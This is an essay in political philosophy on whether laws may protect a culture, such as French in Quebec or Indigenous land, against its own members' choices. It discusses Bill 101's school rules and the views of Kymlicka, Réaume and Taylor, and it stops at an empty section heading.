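# Protecting a culture against its own members' choices

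## What it means to protect a culture from its members' choices

Languages and cultures can die out without anyone suppressing them. Parents speak to their children in a language that will help the children get better jobs, young people move away or marry out, and after a few generations hardly anyone speaks the old language or keeps the old customs. Some governments and communities have responded with laws on schooling, shop signs, marriage and membership. Many of these laws restrict outsiders, but some restrict the culture's own members, and political philosophers disagree about when that is acceptable.

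The Canadian province of Quebec, where most people speak French, is a much-discussed example. In 1977 its legislature adopted the Charter of the French Language, still known as Bill 101, which the pro-independence Parti Québécois government had introduced (Centre for Constitutional Studies, *Bill 101*, 2019). The Charter makes French the usual language of instruction from kindergarten through secondary school, although some children may still attend English public schools (Ministère de l'Éducation, *The Language of Instruction in Québec*).

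Suppose Luc and Hélène live in Montreal with their five-year-old daughter, Camille. Both parents grew up speaking French, went to French schools and speak French at home. They would be grieved to see the language disappear from Quebec. They also want Camille to go to the public English school at the end of their street, because they think perfect English will give her a wider choice of work. They can consistently want both, since one more girl in an English school makes no measurable difference to the future of French. But neither parent had a primary education in English in Canada, so Camille doesn't qualify and the school turns her away. May the law refuse this family in order to protect the language?

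Eight real families in much the same position sued and lost in the Supreme Court of Canada, in *Gosselin (Tutor of) v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2005). All but two of the parents were natives of Quebec who had gone to French schools there. They argued that the province denied them equality because other children could have a public English education and theirs could not. The judges answered that the Canadian constitution guarantees minority-language schooling to the minority, and that nobody can use a general right to equality to rewrite that guarantee. They also worried that children from the English-speaking majority might swamp French minority schools elsewhere in Canada if anyone could enrol. In Quebec, open access to English schools might undermine the majority's wish to protect French, which is a minority language in Canada as a whole. The ruling settled the families' legal claim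 but not the moral question, because a constitution can permit a law that a fair-minded legislature would decline to pass.

### Whose choices, and by what means

Luc and Hélène are adult members of the culture that the law protects, so a law dictating which language they use at work would limit what they do with their own lives. The school rule is different because it governs Camille's education. She is too young to choose, so her parents choose for her, and a government can reply that it must consider her interests too. The law also affects outsiders and newcomers, including many of Quebec's allophones, whose first language is neither French nor English. It requires allophone families to adopt French rather than keep it. That demand could be seen as lighter, because they chose to come, or heavier, because they had no vote when the legislature set the terms.

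It matters which of these people a given argument covers. According to the Government of Quebec, students who could not attend an English high school may still go to college in English. Global News' *Quebec premier-designate Paul St-Pierre Plamondon to be sworn in* (2026) reports that the Parti Québécois returned to power in the October 2026 election with 59 seats, five short of a majority. The new government plans to extend the school rules to colleges, vocational schools, daycare and adult education, according to Rowe (2026) in *PQ government planning legislation imposing Bill 101 at college and other levels*. Students usually enter a CEGEP, the public college between secondary school and university, at about seventeen, and adult learners are older still, so an argument based on what is good for five-year-olds does not cover them.

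The political theorist Jacob Levy's *Classifying Cultural Rights* separates external rules, which restrict non-members in order to protect the members' culture, from internal rules, which govern members' own conduct and which the group enforces by ostracism or expulsion. He gives Mennonite shunning as one example of an internal rule and classifies Quebec's restrictions on English as external. That classification fits an English-speaking shopkeeper, but Luc and Hélène fall between the two categories. They are members, but a public authority applies the rule to them by law, without shunning. The same statute can therefore be an external rule for one family and close to an internal rule for another. This hardly refutes Levy, who says that he designed his categories to be useful and that they don't exhaust the possibilities.

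Laws also differ in whether they supply, require or forbid something. A government can supply schools, broadcasting or free evening classes, which taxpayers fund but anyone may ignore. It can require French lessons, so that Camille might attend an English school but still have to study French every week. Or it can forbid her to attend the English school. As a rough guide, supplying needs the least justification and forbidding the most, though a ban on large English lettering over a shop door probably burdens the owner less than ten years of compulsory lessons burden a reluctant pupil.

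The line between forbidding something and declining to supply it can also be hard to draw. The province may be forbidding Camille an English education or only refusing to fund it, since Luc and Hélène can still pay for English schooling. The English Montreal School Board's *Application for a Certificate of Eligibility* (2024) has parents acknowledge that a child without a valid certificate must attend either a French school or an unsubsidized English private school. But the private option may not last through high school. Some private schools take no subsidy for their elementary grades but do take one for their high school, and Éducaloi's *Rights and Governments*, a plain-language legal guide, warns parents that a child moving up from one to the other will then need the certificate.

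The parents in the Supreme Court of Canada case said that the law excluded whole categories of children from a public service, while the judges said that its purpose was to provide schooling to a minority. The history supports the parents on this narrow point of description, because the government withdrew an option people used to have, which is more than failing to provide one. An act of 1969 had reaffirmed parents' freedom to choose the language of instruction. An act of 1974 made English schooling depend on a language test, and the 1977 Charter replaced the test with conditions based mostly on where and in what language a parent or the child had already gone to school. Private school is not an alternative for parents who cannot afford the fees.

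### What kind of good a language is

Economists call something a public good, such as street lighting, when nobody can easily keep others from enjoying it and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for the rest. Whether a good is public can change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of radio broadcasts, which anyone with a receiver could once pick up but which broadcasters can now restrict. French in Montreal is a public good because no one can stop a newcomer from learning it and an extra speaker uses none of it up.

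Some goods, such as conversation, cannot be enjoyed alone. The legal philosopher Denise Réaume calls these participatory goods, a term she coined, according to Goemans in *Group Rights, Participatory Goods, and Language Policy*. In *Rights and Participatory Goods*, Morauta (2005) cites a 1988 article by Réaume for what he describes as the standard definition, that a participatory good consists in an activity that takes more than one person. A street lamp is different. Many taxpayers may have to combine to produce it, but the lamp is separate from their combining, and one person can enjoy it alone. With friendship, or with speaking one's native language, the shared activity is itself the good, or a large part of it. Morauta claims only that some aspects of these goods have this structure. A person can read a novel in their native language alone, for example.

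This is why protecting a language so often affects what its speakers choose. A city can light a dark street by hiring a contractor. It can also pay for French teachers, dictionaries and television programmes, but it can't buy what Hélène's elderly neighbour cares about, which is living among people who talk to her in French, because that depends on what other people do.

Morauta distinguishes two rights the neighbour might have. A conditional right would let her speak French with anyone who chooses to speak it with her. It resembles the right to marry, which puts no one under a duty to marry her. A stronger right, which he calls an actualization right, would oblige others to speak French with her. He thinks that conditional rights are common but that an actualization right is unlikely in the case of a native language, because the interests it would serve, both the speaker's and other people's,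 are probably too weak to justify obliging anyone to speak it with her.

Réaume's argument, as Goemans summarises it, starts from the weakness of individual interests, and philosophers who argue this way usually conclude that the right belongs to the group. Joseph Raz made a similar argument in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), that individuals are unlikely to have rights to public goods. Morauta rejects one step in this reasoning, because a right can rest partly on the interests of people other than its holder. A parent who looks after a severely disabled child has a claim to public support, largely because of the child's interests. Similarly, the neighbour's claim may draw on the interests of everyone who would gain from a French-speaking city. Morauta doubts that even these interests would be enough in the case of a native language, but he sees no reason in principle why every right of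 this kind must fail. The outcome depends on how strong the interests are and how heavy the duties are. Quebec's legislators have already struck that balance in one area. The statute, in Fasken's *Charter of the French Language Annotated* (2022), gives every consumer a right to service in French and places the duty on shops rather than neighbours.

Compulsion might also spoil the good it is meant to save. Some philosophers hold that a participatory good exists only where people take part willingly. This may well be true of friendship, since someone who spends time with you only because a court orders it is hardly a friend. Morauta's counterexample is a tired trumpeter in a jazz trio who would rather stay at home and plays only because he owes it to his bandmates and his record label. The session still goes well, and the three improvise together as they always do, so the good is fully present.

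Language seems more like the jazz than the friendship. Two people who speak French only because the law sent them to French schools can still enjoy talking to each other. If that's right, compulsion can sometimes sustain a participatory good, and the objection to it needs another basis. One possible basis is that the trumpeter presumably took on his obligations when he joined the band, whereas Camille's would come from being born in Montreal.

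### Language shift

Language shift is the replacement of one language by another in a community's daily life, usually over a few generations. It can happen without anyone deciding to abandon the old language. Typically, the grandparents speak mainly the old language, the parents speak both but use the more profitable one with their children, and the children understand their grandparents but answer them in the new language. The next generation may know only a few songs and the words for food. The shift can reinforce itself, because each family that switches leaves the remaining speakers with fewer people to talk to and less reason to keep using the old language.

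Quebec's fears in the 1960s had a somewhat different source. The Centre for Constitutional Studies describes a sharp fall in the birth rate and a tendency for immigrants to adopt English and send their children to English schools. Some demographers expected English speakers to regain the majority in Montreal they had briefly held in the mid-nineteenth century. The fear was chiefly about newcomers, and partly about too few French-speaking babies. It gives a government a reason to steer immigrants' children into French schools. To refuse Camille on the same ground, the government would also have to argue that many French-speaking parents would choose as hers did, and that English schooling would in time change what their children speak at home.

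### Valuing a culture for its members or for itself

If French slowly vanished from Quebec over 150 years, and everyone alive at the end was as content in English as their ancestors had been in French, people could disagree about whether anything bad had happened. Someone who values a culture instrumentally, for what it gives its members (company, a sense of who they are, and a range of meaningful options), would find little to regret once the hardships of the transition were over. Someone who values it intrinsically, for itself, would say the world had lost something even if no one was worse off.

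Quebec's legislators have drawn on both ideas. In the preamble, as Fasken reproduces it, they call French "the instrument by which that people has articulated its identity", which is a reason based on what the language does for its speakers. They also appeal to a changed view around the world of "the worth of national cultures", which is closer to the other kind of reason.

Morauta also calls participatory goods intrinsic, meaning that the shared activity is worth having even if it produces nothing else. But the activity is still a good for the people who take part. Hélène can love speaking French with her mother for its own sake without believing that French ought to outlast everyone who loves it.

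On the instrumental view, if families like Camille's stop wanting what French gives them, most of the reason to protect it disappears, except where their choices harm others who still want it. On the intrinsic view, there is still reason to protect French if these families change their minds, but defenders of this view have to explain why Camille should make sacrifices for a value that may do her no good.

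Philosophers would give Luc and Hélène different advice. Will Kymlicka, a Canadian political philosopher, accepts external protections, which shield a group from outsiders' decisions, but rejects internal restrictions, by which a group limits its own members' freedom. Others hold that a political community may make the survival of its culture a public goal, and act to ensure that there are French speakers a century from now, so long as it respects fundamental rights. Their critics reply that a culture has no claim to survive once its members no longer wish to keep it going. More permissive philosophers would let a group restrict its members about as strictly as it likes, provided that they are free to leave. Some would first ask whether Montreal's parents face a collective action problem, in which each family does what is best for its own child and nearly all regret the result. If they do,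 Luc and Hélène might have good reason to vote for the rule that turns their daughter away.

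## Kymlicka's rule: shield the group from outsiders, not from its members

In *Liberalism, Community and Culture* (1989) and *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), Kymlicka argued that liberals should support some minority rights and reject others, in both cases because individual freedom matters. Until the late 1980s, most philosophers who wrote about minority rights assumed that such rights put the group before the individual. Those who prized individual freedom therefore tended to oppose them, while those who thought liberals made too much of it tended to defend them. Kymlicka thought both sides had misunderstood how minority rights relate to individual freedom.

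Kymlicka's main example in the first book was the Indigenous peoples of Canada. Spinner-Halev (2016), in *Uncertain Theoretical Foundations of Cultural Rights*, explains why their case was awkward for liberals at the time. Many liberals had taken as their model of a mistreated minority Black Americans, who wanted entry to a society that had shut them out. But many Indigenous people wanted to keep their own communities and laws. When Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau called for an end to the separate recognition of Indigenous peoples, he was offering an equality that many of them did not want.

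### The argument in steps

Put together from the two books, Kymlicka's argument runs roughly like this:

1. People need to be free to choose how to live, and to change their minds later, because a life goes well only if the person living it endorses it.
2. Choosing requires options, and the person choosing has to understand what the options mean.
3. A societal culture supplies both the options and the understanding.
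4. Most people have such a strong bond to their own societal culture that nobody can reasonably expect them to give it up.
5. The majority's culture is secure, but a minority can lose its culture through decisions that outsiders make.
6. Members of the minority did not choose this disadvantage, and justice requires governments to correct serious inequalities that people did not choose.
7. Governments should therefore protect minority cultures from outsiders' decisions, so that members of the minority have the same opportunity as everyone else to live and work in their own culture.

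Kymlicka argues that people's options depend on their culture. A farmer's daughter who is wondering whether to become a notary, for example, needs permission, but she also has to know what notaries do, why people respect or mock them, and what she would give up by leaving the farm. She learned all this in a particular language, from people who share a history with her. Kymlicka calls the culture that supplies such knowledge a context of choice, because it makes a range of meaningful options available to its members. He classes access to it as a primary good, the American philosopher John Rawls's term for something people need whatever else they want.

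Kymlicka has in mind a societal culture, which he describes in *Politics in the Vernacular* (2001) as concentrated in a territory and centred on a shared language that people use in schools, the media, the law, the economy and government. Its members need not share a religion or family customs, so Christians and atheists, farmers and city lawyers can all belong to the same one.

Kymlicka introduced this concept in his second book, in 1995. In 1989 he wrote more loosely of a "cultural structure" and relied heavily on the idea that people lose self-respect when others despise or neglect their culture. Spinner-Halev thinks this argument applies too widely, since people can also stake their self-respect on a church or even a sports team, and he suggests this may be why Kymlicka relies on it less in the second book. That book also separates national minorities, which had their own functioning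 societies before a larger state absorbed them, from immigrant groups. National minorities can claim the powers they need to keep a whole society going, while immigrants can claim fair terms for joining their new society, such as an exemption for Jewish shopkeepers from Sunday closing laws.

Kymlicka (1998), in *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice*, gives three ways outsiders' decisions could destroy a minority's culture even in a country that respects everyone's individual rights, such as the rights to speak, worship and vote. A government can encourage so many settlers to move into the minority's homeland that they outnumber the people already there. It can draw internal boundaries that split the minority up, as France did after the Revolution when it divided the historical regions of the Basques and the Bretons into departments. Or it can run all public business in the majority's language.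 Minority parents then have little reason to choose a primary school in their own language, because any good job will require later education in the majority's.

A state can't leave culture alone the way many states leave religion alone, because it can do without an official church but has to run its schools and courts in some language. Kymlicka points to the United States, which people often describe as culturally neutral because its constitution names no official language. American politicians deliberately drew state boundaries, and timed the admission of new states, so that English speakers would form a majority in all fifty. Schools must teach children English, and most immigrants have to learn it to become citizens. Kymlicka doesn't object to all of this, but he thinks a government that does so much for the majority's language cannot call it special treatment when a minority asks for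 similar help.

### What the rule permits and forbids

Kymlicka defines an external protection as a right that a group claims against the larger society to limit the impact of outside pressures, such as that society's economic or political decisions. For example, a national minority might require newcomers to live in its territory for several years before they can vote in local elections. An internal restriction is a right that a group claims against its own members to limit the impact of dissent, such as decisions to stop following traditional customs. A requirement that members attend a particular church is an internal restriction.

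Taken literally, the second definition would cover much of ordinary government, since every state limits what its citizens may do. In *Restriciones internas y protecciones externas*, a Spanish excerpt from *Multicultural Citizenship*, Kymlicka therefore reserves the term "internal restriction" for cases in which a group restricts its members' basic civil and political liberties in the name of cultural tradition or religious orthodoxy. Examples include compulsory church attendance and laws that hold women to traditional roles. He excludes civic duties such as paying taxes, serving on juries and, in Australia, voting, because they sustain liberal rights and democratic institutions.

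External protections can be unjust too. Critics usually cite South African apartheid, in which a white minority claimed special protection from the rest of the population and used it to dominate them. Kymlicka's rule therefore accepts minority rights only if they both protect the freedom of individuals within the group and promote equality between groups, rather than letting one dominate another.

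Kymlicka rejects internal restrictions for the same reasons he supports protecting minority cultures from outsiders. On his account, a culture deserves public support because it helps its members choose a way of life and reconsider it. A rule that punishes people for leaving the church or questioning their elders makes reconsidering harder, so its defenders can't appeal to the value of reconsidering. They can't appeal to equality either. English-speaking Canadians have no guarantee that other English-speaking Canadians will keep up their grandparents' customs, and many have not. A minority that demanded such a guarantee would be asking for something the majority doesn't have.

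This reasoning has a gap, though. A legislature might take away a small freedom now to keep a range of options open for everyone later, and it could sincerely say it was acting for the sake of freedom. Kymlicka won't let a group trade away basic liberties for the security of its culture, but he leaves open whether it may restrict lesser freedoms, such as the freedom to sell land to whomever one chooses.

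### A culture's existence and its character

Cultures change constantly, so anyone who wants to protect one has to say which changes count as losing it. In 1989 Kymlicka distinguished a culture's existence from its character. Its character is the norms, values and institutions that its members have at a given time, including churches and political parties. The culture itself is the community within which people hold those values, and it can survive when they abandon them.

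He illustrated this with Quebec's Quiet Revolution. In the 1960s French-speaking Quebecers, whose Catholic Church had dominated schooling and much of social life, quickly built a secular society. Kymlicka argued that their culture had survived and only its character had changed, because Quebec still had a French-speaking society, whose members had used their freedom to live differently. A devout Quebecer in 1970 might well have felt that the culture was dying. In Kymlicka's view, though, a government would have been wrong to preserve its old character by forcing people to stay Catholic.

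Callan, in *Kymlicka on Cultural Rights and Liberalism*, accepts the example but doubts that a community's survival is enough. He compares Quebec with China. The Chinese community survived the Cultural Revolution, but its institutions broke down on a massive scale, and people caught up in the chaos could hardly choose how to live. Quebecers came through their upheaval well because their political and economic institutions kept working. If Callan is right, members' freedom depends on some of their culture's content as well as on its continuity. Kymlicka's later concept of a societal culture meets much of this objection because it includes working institutions in the definition.

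In *Regrouping in Defence of Minority Rights*, McDonald (1996) accepts that a nation defined by its language can become liberal and remain the same nation. He is less sure about a nation organised around a religious doctrine that is inconsistent with individual autonomy. If its members become free to question the doctrine and most of them abandon it, there may be no underlying community left. Kymlicka argues that liberals should try to liberalise such nations rather than dissolve them, and he points out that Western nations were once illiberal too. That is a good reason not to assume that other cultures can't change, but it doesn't show that all of them would survive the change.

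Language is an even harder case for Kymlicka, although his critics say less about it. McDonald reads him as holding that members' decisions can change a culture's character, but only outsiders' decisions can threaten its existence. Language shift seems to be a counterexample. A shared language is part of what makes something a societal culture, so if French-speaking parents gradually brought up their children in English, the members themselves would end the French-speaking societal culture.

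Kymlicka could reply that they would not have acted alone. He argues in his 1998 article that a government decides which languages will thrive when it chooses the official ones, and that parents respond to the resulting incentives. He adds that majority politicians then perversely cite low enrolment in minority-language schools as evidence that the minority doesn't care about its language. His argument is often right, and it matters for families like Luc and Hélène's, who want English for their daughter because of the jobs it opens up. But it makes the line between outsiders' pressure and members' choices much less clear. Nearly every choice a member of a small culture makes is partly a response to the economic weight of a larger one. If that made a choice count as outside pressure, a group could justify restricting almost anything its members did as protection from outsiders.

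### Land that members cannot sell

Indigenous land shows how hard it can be to protect a group from outsiders without limiting what its members do. Kymlicka lists land reserved for a minority's exclusive use among the protections it may need against settlers. If members could sell freely, a few families in need of money might sell to outsiders, who could then grow numerous enough to outvote the community on its own territory. So rules usually prevent sales of the land to non-members or require the community's consent.

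Suppose Dana has a house on a reserve in Canada and wants to borrow money to open a garage. Most Canadians in her position would offer the house as security, and a bank would lend because it could sell the house if they didn't repay. But the online text *The Modern Treaty Era* explains that creditors cannot seize reserve land, so it is no use to them as collateral. If they could seize it, the land could soon belong to people outside the community. A mortgage is in effect a conditional sale to an outsider, so a rule that blocks such sales has to block mortgages too.

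In *Multicultural Citizenship*, Kymlicka admits that members who can't borrow against their land have lost a significant freedom, but he regards the loss as a natural by-product of protecting the land from outsiders. He doesn't call it an internal restriction, because it violates no basic civil or political liberty. Dana can still criticise the band council, stand for election to it, change her religion or move to Toronto.

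Kymlicka's definitions suggest that the land rule should be classified by its purpose, since he describes each kind of claim by the threat it is designed to meet. The rule is meant to keep outsiders from taking over, which would make it an external protection. But a group can easily claim an acceptable purpose for a rule that restricts its members. A council that forbade its members to marry outsiders could say that it only wanted to stop outsiders from acquiring land through marriage, and some councillors might be sincere.

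If we classified the rule by its effects, it would be an internal restriction, because Dana can't get her loan. But almost every external protection would then be an internal restriction too. A residency requirement for voters hurts a member whose new husband comes from elsewhere and can't vote for years. An official-language policy hurts a member who would have preferred to work in the majority's language. The distinction would then be of little use for deciding which protections to adopt.

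Classifying the rule by whom it addresses works no better. A law that bars outsiders from buying the land forbids the same sales as a law that bars members from selling it to outsiders. A drafter could move the law from one category to the other by rewording it, without changing Dana's position.

Kymlicka's treatment of the case depends mainly on the kind of freedom at stake. He rejects any measure that takes away a basic liberty, even when its supporters sincerely want to keep outsiders away, but he is prepared to accept the loss of a less important freedom for the sake of protection. This rule is workable, but many burdens on members are real without violating a basic liberty. When such a burden is called a by-product of protection, the next question should be whether it is necessary. Dana's inability to mortgage her house to a bank passes that test fairly well, since it is hard to see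 how else the land could stay in the community. A ban on selling the house to her cousin, who is also a member, would fail, because the cousin's ownership would let no outsider in. Refusing building permits to people who had criticised the council would also fail. Quebec's school rule is another real but lesser burden on members, because it keeps the children of French speakers, as well as newcomers, in French schools.

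It also matters who made the rule. In *Self-Government and the Inalienability of Aboriginal Title*, McNeil discusses a related restriction. Aboriginal title is a land right that Canadian courts recognise, and its holders can give it up only by surrendering it to the Crown. McNeil accepts that Indigenous peoples once needed protection from unscrupulous settlers, but thinks it paternalistic to justify the restriction that way today. The same point applies to Dana's case. If her community chose to keep its land off the market, her neighbours have outvoted her. If the federal government chose for them, outsiders are limiting the members' freedom for their own good, which is closer to what Kymlicka wanted to protect minorities from.

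### Who may enforce the rule

Some groups impose restrictions on their members that Kymlicka considers unjust, but he treats it as a separate question whether the national government should stop these restrictions. In *Multicultural Citizenship* he compares national minorities with foreign countries. Many liberals who would never let one state take over another's courts to improve its laws would let a state do this to an Indigenous people within its borders, even though it may have gained authority over them by conquest. He thinks liberals should normally rely on persuasion and support for reformers inside the group, but he makes exceptions for gross and systematic violations of human rights, such as slavery and genocide.

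Kymlicka illustrates the point with American Indian tribes. Tribal councils were historically exempt from the federal Bill of Rights, and most Indian groups objected strongly when Congress passed the Indian Civil Rights Act in 1968 to change this. Kymlicka explains such objections by distrust of the Supreme Court, whereas many liberals take them as a sign that tribal leaders want to be free to mistreat their members. The Court had approved the conquest that took the tribes' land and power, it had denied their rights on racist grounds, and no Indian had sat on it. Kymlicka quotes the political theorist Joseph Carens's observation that people may experience "a lot of the institution and very little of the principle", and argues that they could reasonably accept a principle of equal treatment while refusing to let that court apply it to them.

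Kymlicka sees no justification for exempting any minority government, including tribal governments, from human rights. Many Indigenous groups, he reports, would accept a system in which complaints went first to their own courts and then to an international court, so long as the international court also checked whether the national government was keeping its treaties. He finds this demand reasonable but doesn't defend any particular design for such a court. He insists that anyone who holds minority governments to account for individual rights should also hold national governments to account for minority rights. The American and Canadian governments have refused to let any international body overrule them on treaty rights.

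Kymlicka also suspects that some internal restrictions result from a lack of external protections. Drawing on Réaume, he suggests that a minority that can't get the larger society to respect its lands and institutions may restrict its own members because they are the only people it has some control over. He doesn't estimate how many cases fit this pattern. Where this is true, a government that wants to help dissenters in a minority might do more for them by honouring a land claim than by having its courts intervene.

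The weakness of Kymlicka's position is that it can leave people who need help now without any. Suppose a tribe denies a woman a benefit that it gives to men, and its own court upholds the decision. Kymlicka would agree that this was unjust, and would say that an impartial tribunal should hear her appeal. But if no such tribunal exists, and her case isn't grave enough to count as a gross violation, she has nowhere to appeal, even though the federal court might have ruled in her favour. Kymlicka has good reasons to distrust that court, which has a bad record on treaties, but on his view the weakest members of the group suffer much of the resulting harm.

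### Whether it has to be one's own culture

Many critics accept that people need some culture to be able to choose, but deny that it must be the one they grew up in. As Spinner-Halev points out, Trudeau wanted Indigenous people to join Canadian culture, which has plenty of options, rather than be left without any culture. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron made a version of this objection, pointing to people who move between cultures and live well.

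Kymlicka replies that such people have waived a right. Somebody who emigrates by choice gives up the chance to live in their own culture, just as a monk gives up the chance to be rich, and neither example shows that a government may take these things from people who want to keep them. Most people do want to keep their culture, he says, and he suspects that the reasons lie deep in the human condition. McDonald objects that even if an attachment is common, this doesn't show that people are entitled to have others accommodate it, and that national feeling might be a widespread fault. Spinner-Halev notes that Kymlicka offers little empirical evidence for the bond, though he doesn't doubt that many people feel it. Watson (2009), in *Culture, Autonomy, and Nationhood*, a law thesis that Kymlicka co-supervised, argues that how hard it is to change cultures varies a great deal with the person, the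 two cultures and how gradual the change is, so one can't assume that it is always too much to ask.

A better reply appeals to fairness. Kymlicka imagines the United Nations voting, freely and democratically, to merge all the countries of the Americas into a single Spanish-speaking state. English-speaking Canadians and Americans would still have a culture full of meaningful options, but he knows of none who would agree to it. If they may insist on a public life in English, it is hard to see why French or Cree speakers should have to settle for a larger culture. This reply requires only that the majority's and the minority's attachments be treated the same way, however deep those attachments are. It counts against outsiders who would take a culture away, but it gives a group no reason to hold on to members who are content to leave.

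### Nations that need more than protection from outsiders

Watson's main objection is that external protections will not always be enough. Even with self-government and language rights, some minority nations could keep their societal cultures only by limiting their own members' freedom. In these cases Kymlicka's two commitments conflict, because he wants national minorities to be able to sustain their cultures but would forbid some of the measures this might require. Watson would have governments decide case by case, weighing the hardship that members would face in joining another culture against the illiberal measures needed to prevent it. He concludes that liberals should accept some restrictions of this kind in Quebec, because the alternative would be too hard on individual Quebecers.

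In a sentence that Watson quotes, Kymlicka says that liberal states should aim to give national groups "the opportunity to sustain themselves as a distinct culture, if they so choose". He never promised that every nation would survive. If a minority controls its schools, has secure territory and can use its language at work, and its members still drift away from the culture, then it has had that opportunity, and its disappearance would be sad but not unjust. Few minorities have ever been in that position, so it would be rash to conclude from the languages that have already died that protection against outsiders doesn't work.

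This reply is consistent, but it may offer less than it appears to. Kymlicka reports evidence that a language lasts from one generation to the next only where its speakers predominate in a territory and it is the language of opportunity. A small nation beside a very large one could have trouble meeting those conditions by persuasion alone. The words "if they so choose" are also ambiguous. A people can vote by a wide margin to keep its language while most of its families individually raise their children in another, and Kymlicka's rule doesn't settle which of these is the people's choice.

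## The case for making a culture's survival a public goal

Charles Taylor, a philosopher from Montreal, would give great weight to a people's vote to keep its language, even if many of its families are gradually ceasing to use it. In *The Politics of Recognition* (1992), he argues that Quebecers may decide together that French should survive, pass laws to bring this about, and apply those laws to people who would choose otherwise. He thinks they can do this and still be liberals, provided they protect fundamental rights and respect those who don't share the aim.

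### A liberal society with a shared aim

Many liberals would reject this, for reasons Taylor takes mainly from the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Dworkin distinguishes our views about what makes a life good from our commitment to treat each other fairly whatever those views are. He holds that a liberal society unites around the commitment to fairness and takes no official position on the good life. If a legislature declares one way of living better than another, it tells citizens who live differently that their view counts for less than the majority's. Taylor traces this idea to Kant, for whom human dignity lies in the power to direct one's own life.

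Quebec's governments don't try to meet this standard. They take it for granted that the survival of French culture is good, so they are not neutral between people who want to stay true to their ancestral culture and people who want to break away from it. Taylor doesn't think this makes Quebec illiberal. In his view, a society can organise itself around an idea of the good life without looking down on people who reject that idea, and whether it is liberal depends on how it treats its minorities and what rights it gives to everyone. He expects tensions, but no worse than those any liberal state faces when it tries to combine liberty with equality.

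Taylor separates the demand that outsiders let a culture defend itself, within reasonable bounds, from the further demand that they recognise it as equal in worth to every other culture. He has serious doubts about the second demand, but the case for Quebec's language laws doesn't depend on it. An Albertan who finds Quebec's novels dull could still accept that Quebecers may act to keep their language.

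Shortly before Taylor wrote, Canadians had argued over the Meech Lake accord, a failed constitutional amendment that would have recognised Quebec as a "distinct society". Courts would have had to consider this status when interpreting the rest of the constitution, including the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Many people outside Quebec wanted the Charter to take precedence. Taylor saw some old prejudice in their opposition to the accord, but also a real disagreement about what liberalism requires.

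His own version depends on distinguishing fundamental liberties from what he calls "privileges and immunities". No government should ever infringe the fundamental liberties, which include the rights to life, liberty, due process, free speech and the free practice of religion. Privileges and immunities are important, but a legislature may restrict them if it has a strong reason. He puts the language of commercial signs in this lower category, and thinks that people who call it a fundamental right overlook an essential boundary. A legislature could therefore stop a Montreal bookseller from putting an English sign over her door, but not from selling a book that attacked the sign law.

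Taylor mentions the school rule and the sign rule together as restrictions that Quebecers have accepted for the sake of survival, so he presumably also puts Luc and Hélène's wish for an English school in the lower category. Kymlicka might well reach the same verdict, because the rule takes away no basic civil or political liberty. But their reasons differ, and the difference matters for how long the protection should last.

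### People who do not exist yet

In a footnote, Taylor objects that Kymlicka's argument doesn't support what minorities are asking for. Kymlicka starts from the needs of people who depend on a culture in order to choose how to live. Taylor writes that this reasoning is valid "(perhaps)" for people now living who can flourish only in their own culture. But it doesn't justify measures to keep the culture going through indefinite future generations, which is what French Canadians have long meant by *la survivance*. If Hélène's elderly neighbour speaks only French, she has a strong claim to a doctor and a court that can understand her. But if her great-grandchildren are all at ease in English, a claim based on her needs will end when she and people like her die.

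Taylor considers whether a neutral government could preserve French as a resource, like clean air or green spaces, for anyone who wanted to use it. He thinks this describes some of the Canadian government's bilingualism policies, but not Quebec's laws, which are also meant to ensure that people will want to use French in the future. He says policies like Quebec's "actively seek to create members of the community".

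A culture's survival is an unusual public goal, as a comparison with clean air shows. People born in 2150 will need clean air whatever we do now, so we can wrong them by polluting it, but they will need French only if somebody brings them up in it. If everyone in Montreal grows up in English by then, nobody there will lack a language they need to live well. One of them may still feel deprived when she finds her great-grandmother's letters and cannot read them, and her claim to that particular inheritance probably has some force. But most of what future people can claim from us is a culture that works well, and an English-speaking culture would give them that.

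The claim looks stronger if it belongs to people alive today. Taylor asks what could be more legitimate than wanting one's identity never to be lost. People do care about what happens after they die, and the law enforces some of their wishes, such as those in wills. But these wishes have less authority when they concern how other people will live. A baker can teach his granddaughter to bake and hope she takes over the shop, but he can't commit her to it. If Taylor wants to give a people more authority over its descendants than the baker has over his, he has to explain what makes a culture different.

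### Goods that people can only have together

Taylor's earlier essay "Irreducibly Social Goods" (1990) gives part of an explanation. Irreducibly social goods are close to Réaume's participatory goods, because nobody can break their value down into separate benefits to individuals. As Moore explains in *Charles Taylor's Langue/Parole and Alasdair MacIntyre's Networks of Giving and Receiving*, Taylor uses friendship as his example and contrasts it with national defence.

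Taylor also applies the idea to whole cultures. He borrows the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure's distinction between individual acts of speech and the language as a system, as Keba (2010) explains in *Charles Taylor and the Possibility of Individualism about Identity*. When Hélène teases her brother-in-law at dinner, the joke is hers, but the words and the tone that marks them as affectionate come from a system that no single speaker invented. That system lasts only as long as people keep speaking. Taylor thinks culture and action are related in the same way. If we value what people do and feel within a culture, he argues, we have to value the culture itself, not treat it as a replaceable tool. He writes that cultures are worth fostering "not as contingent instruments, but for themselves" (quoted in Rothfork's course notes, *Charles Taylor, Philosophical Arguments (1995)*).

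The political theorist Chandran Kukathas objects that only individuals can enjoy anything, so every good must in the end be a good for individuals. Keba answers, convincingly, that Taylor never denied this. Taylor claims that some things are good for us together, and that we can't understand their value by studying each person in isolation.

Keba raises a different objection to Taylor, who values culture as a background condition of human action. Culture has background conditions of its own. People in one culture may see death as a release and people in another as a defeat, but all of them are interpreting the same biological fact. Keba thinks it arbitrary to stop at culture and give it a special status. Culture may still have value, as oxygen does, which is also a condition of everything we do, but a government needs some further reason to put culture ahead of the other things people depend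 on.

Taylor also faces the objection that critics put to Kymlicka, since Camille would still have a language and a culture if she grew up speaking English. To justify protecting French in particular, he has to appeal to the jokes, songs and friendships that people can have only in French. These help explain why French speakers can't each secure the good privately, and so why they might pursue it through law. Taylor argues in his 1992 essay that such a good is a matter for public policy precisely because people must seek it in common. But it remains unclear what Camille owes to people who want her to take part.

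### Other foundations: identity and the rights of peoples

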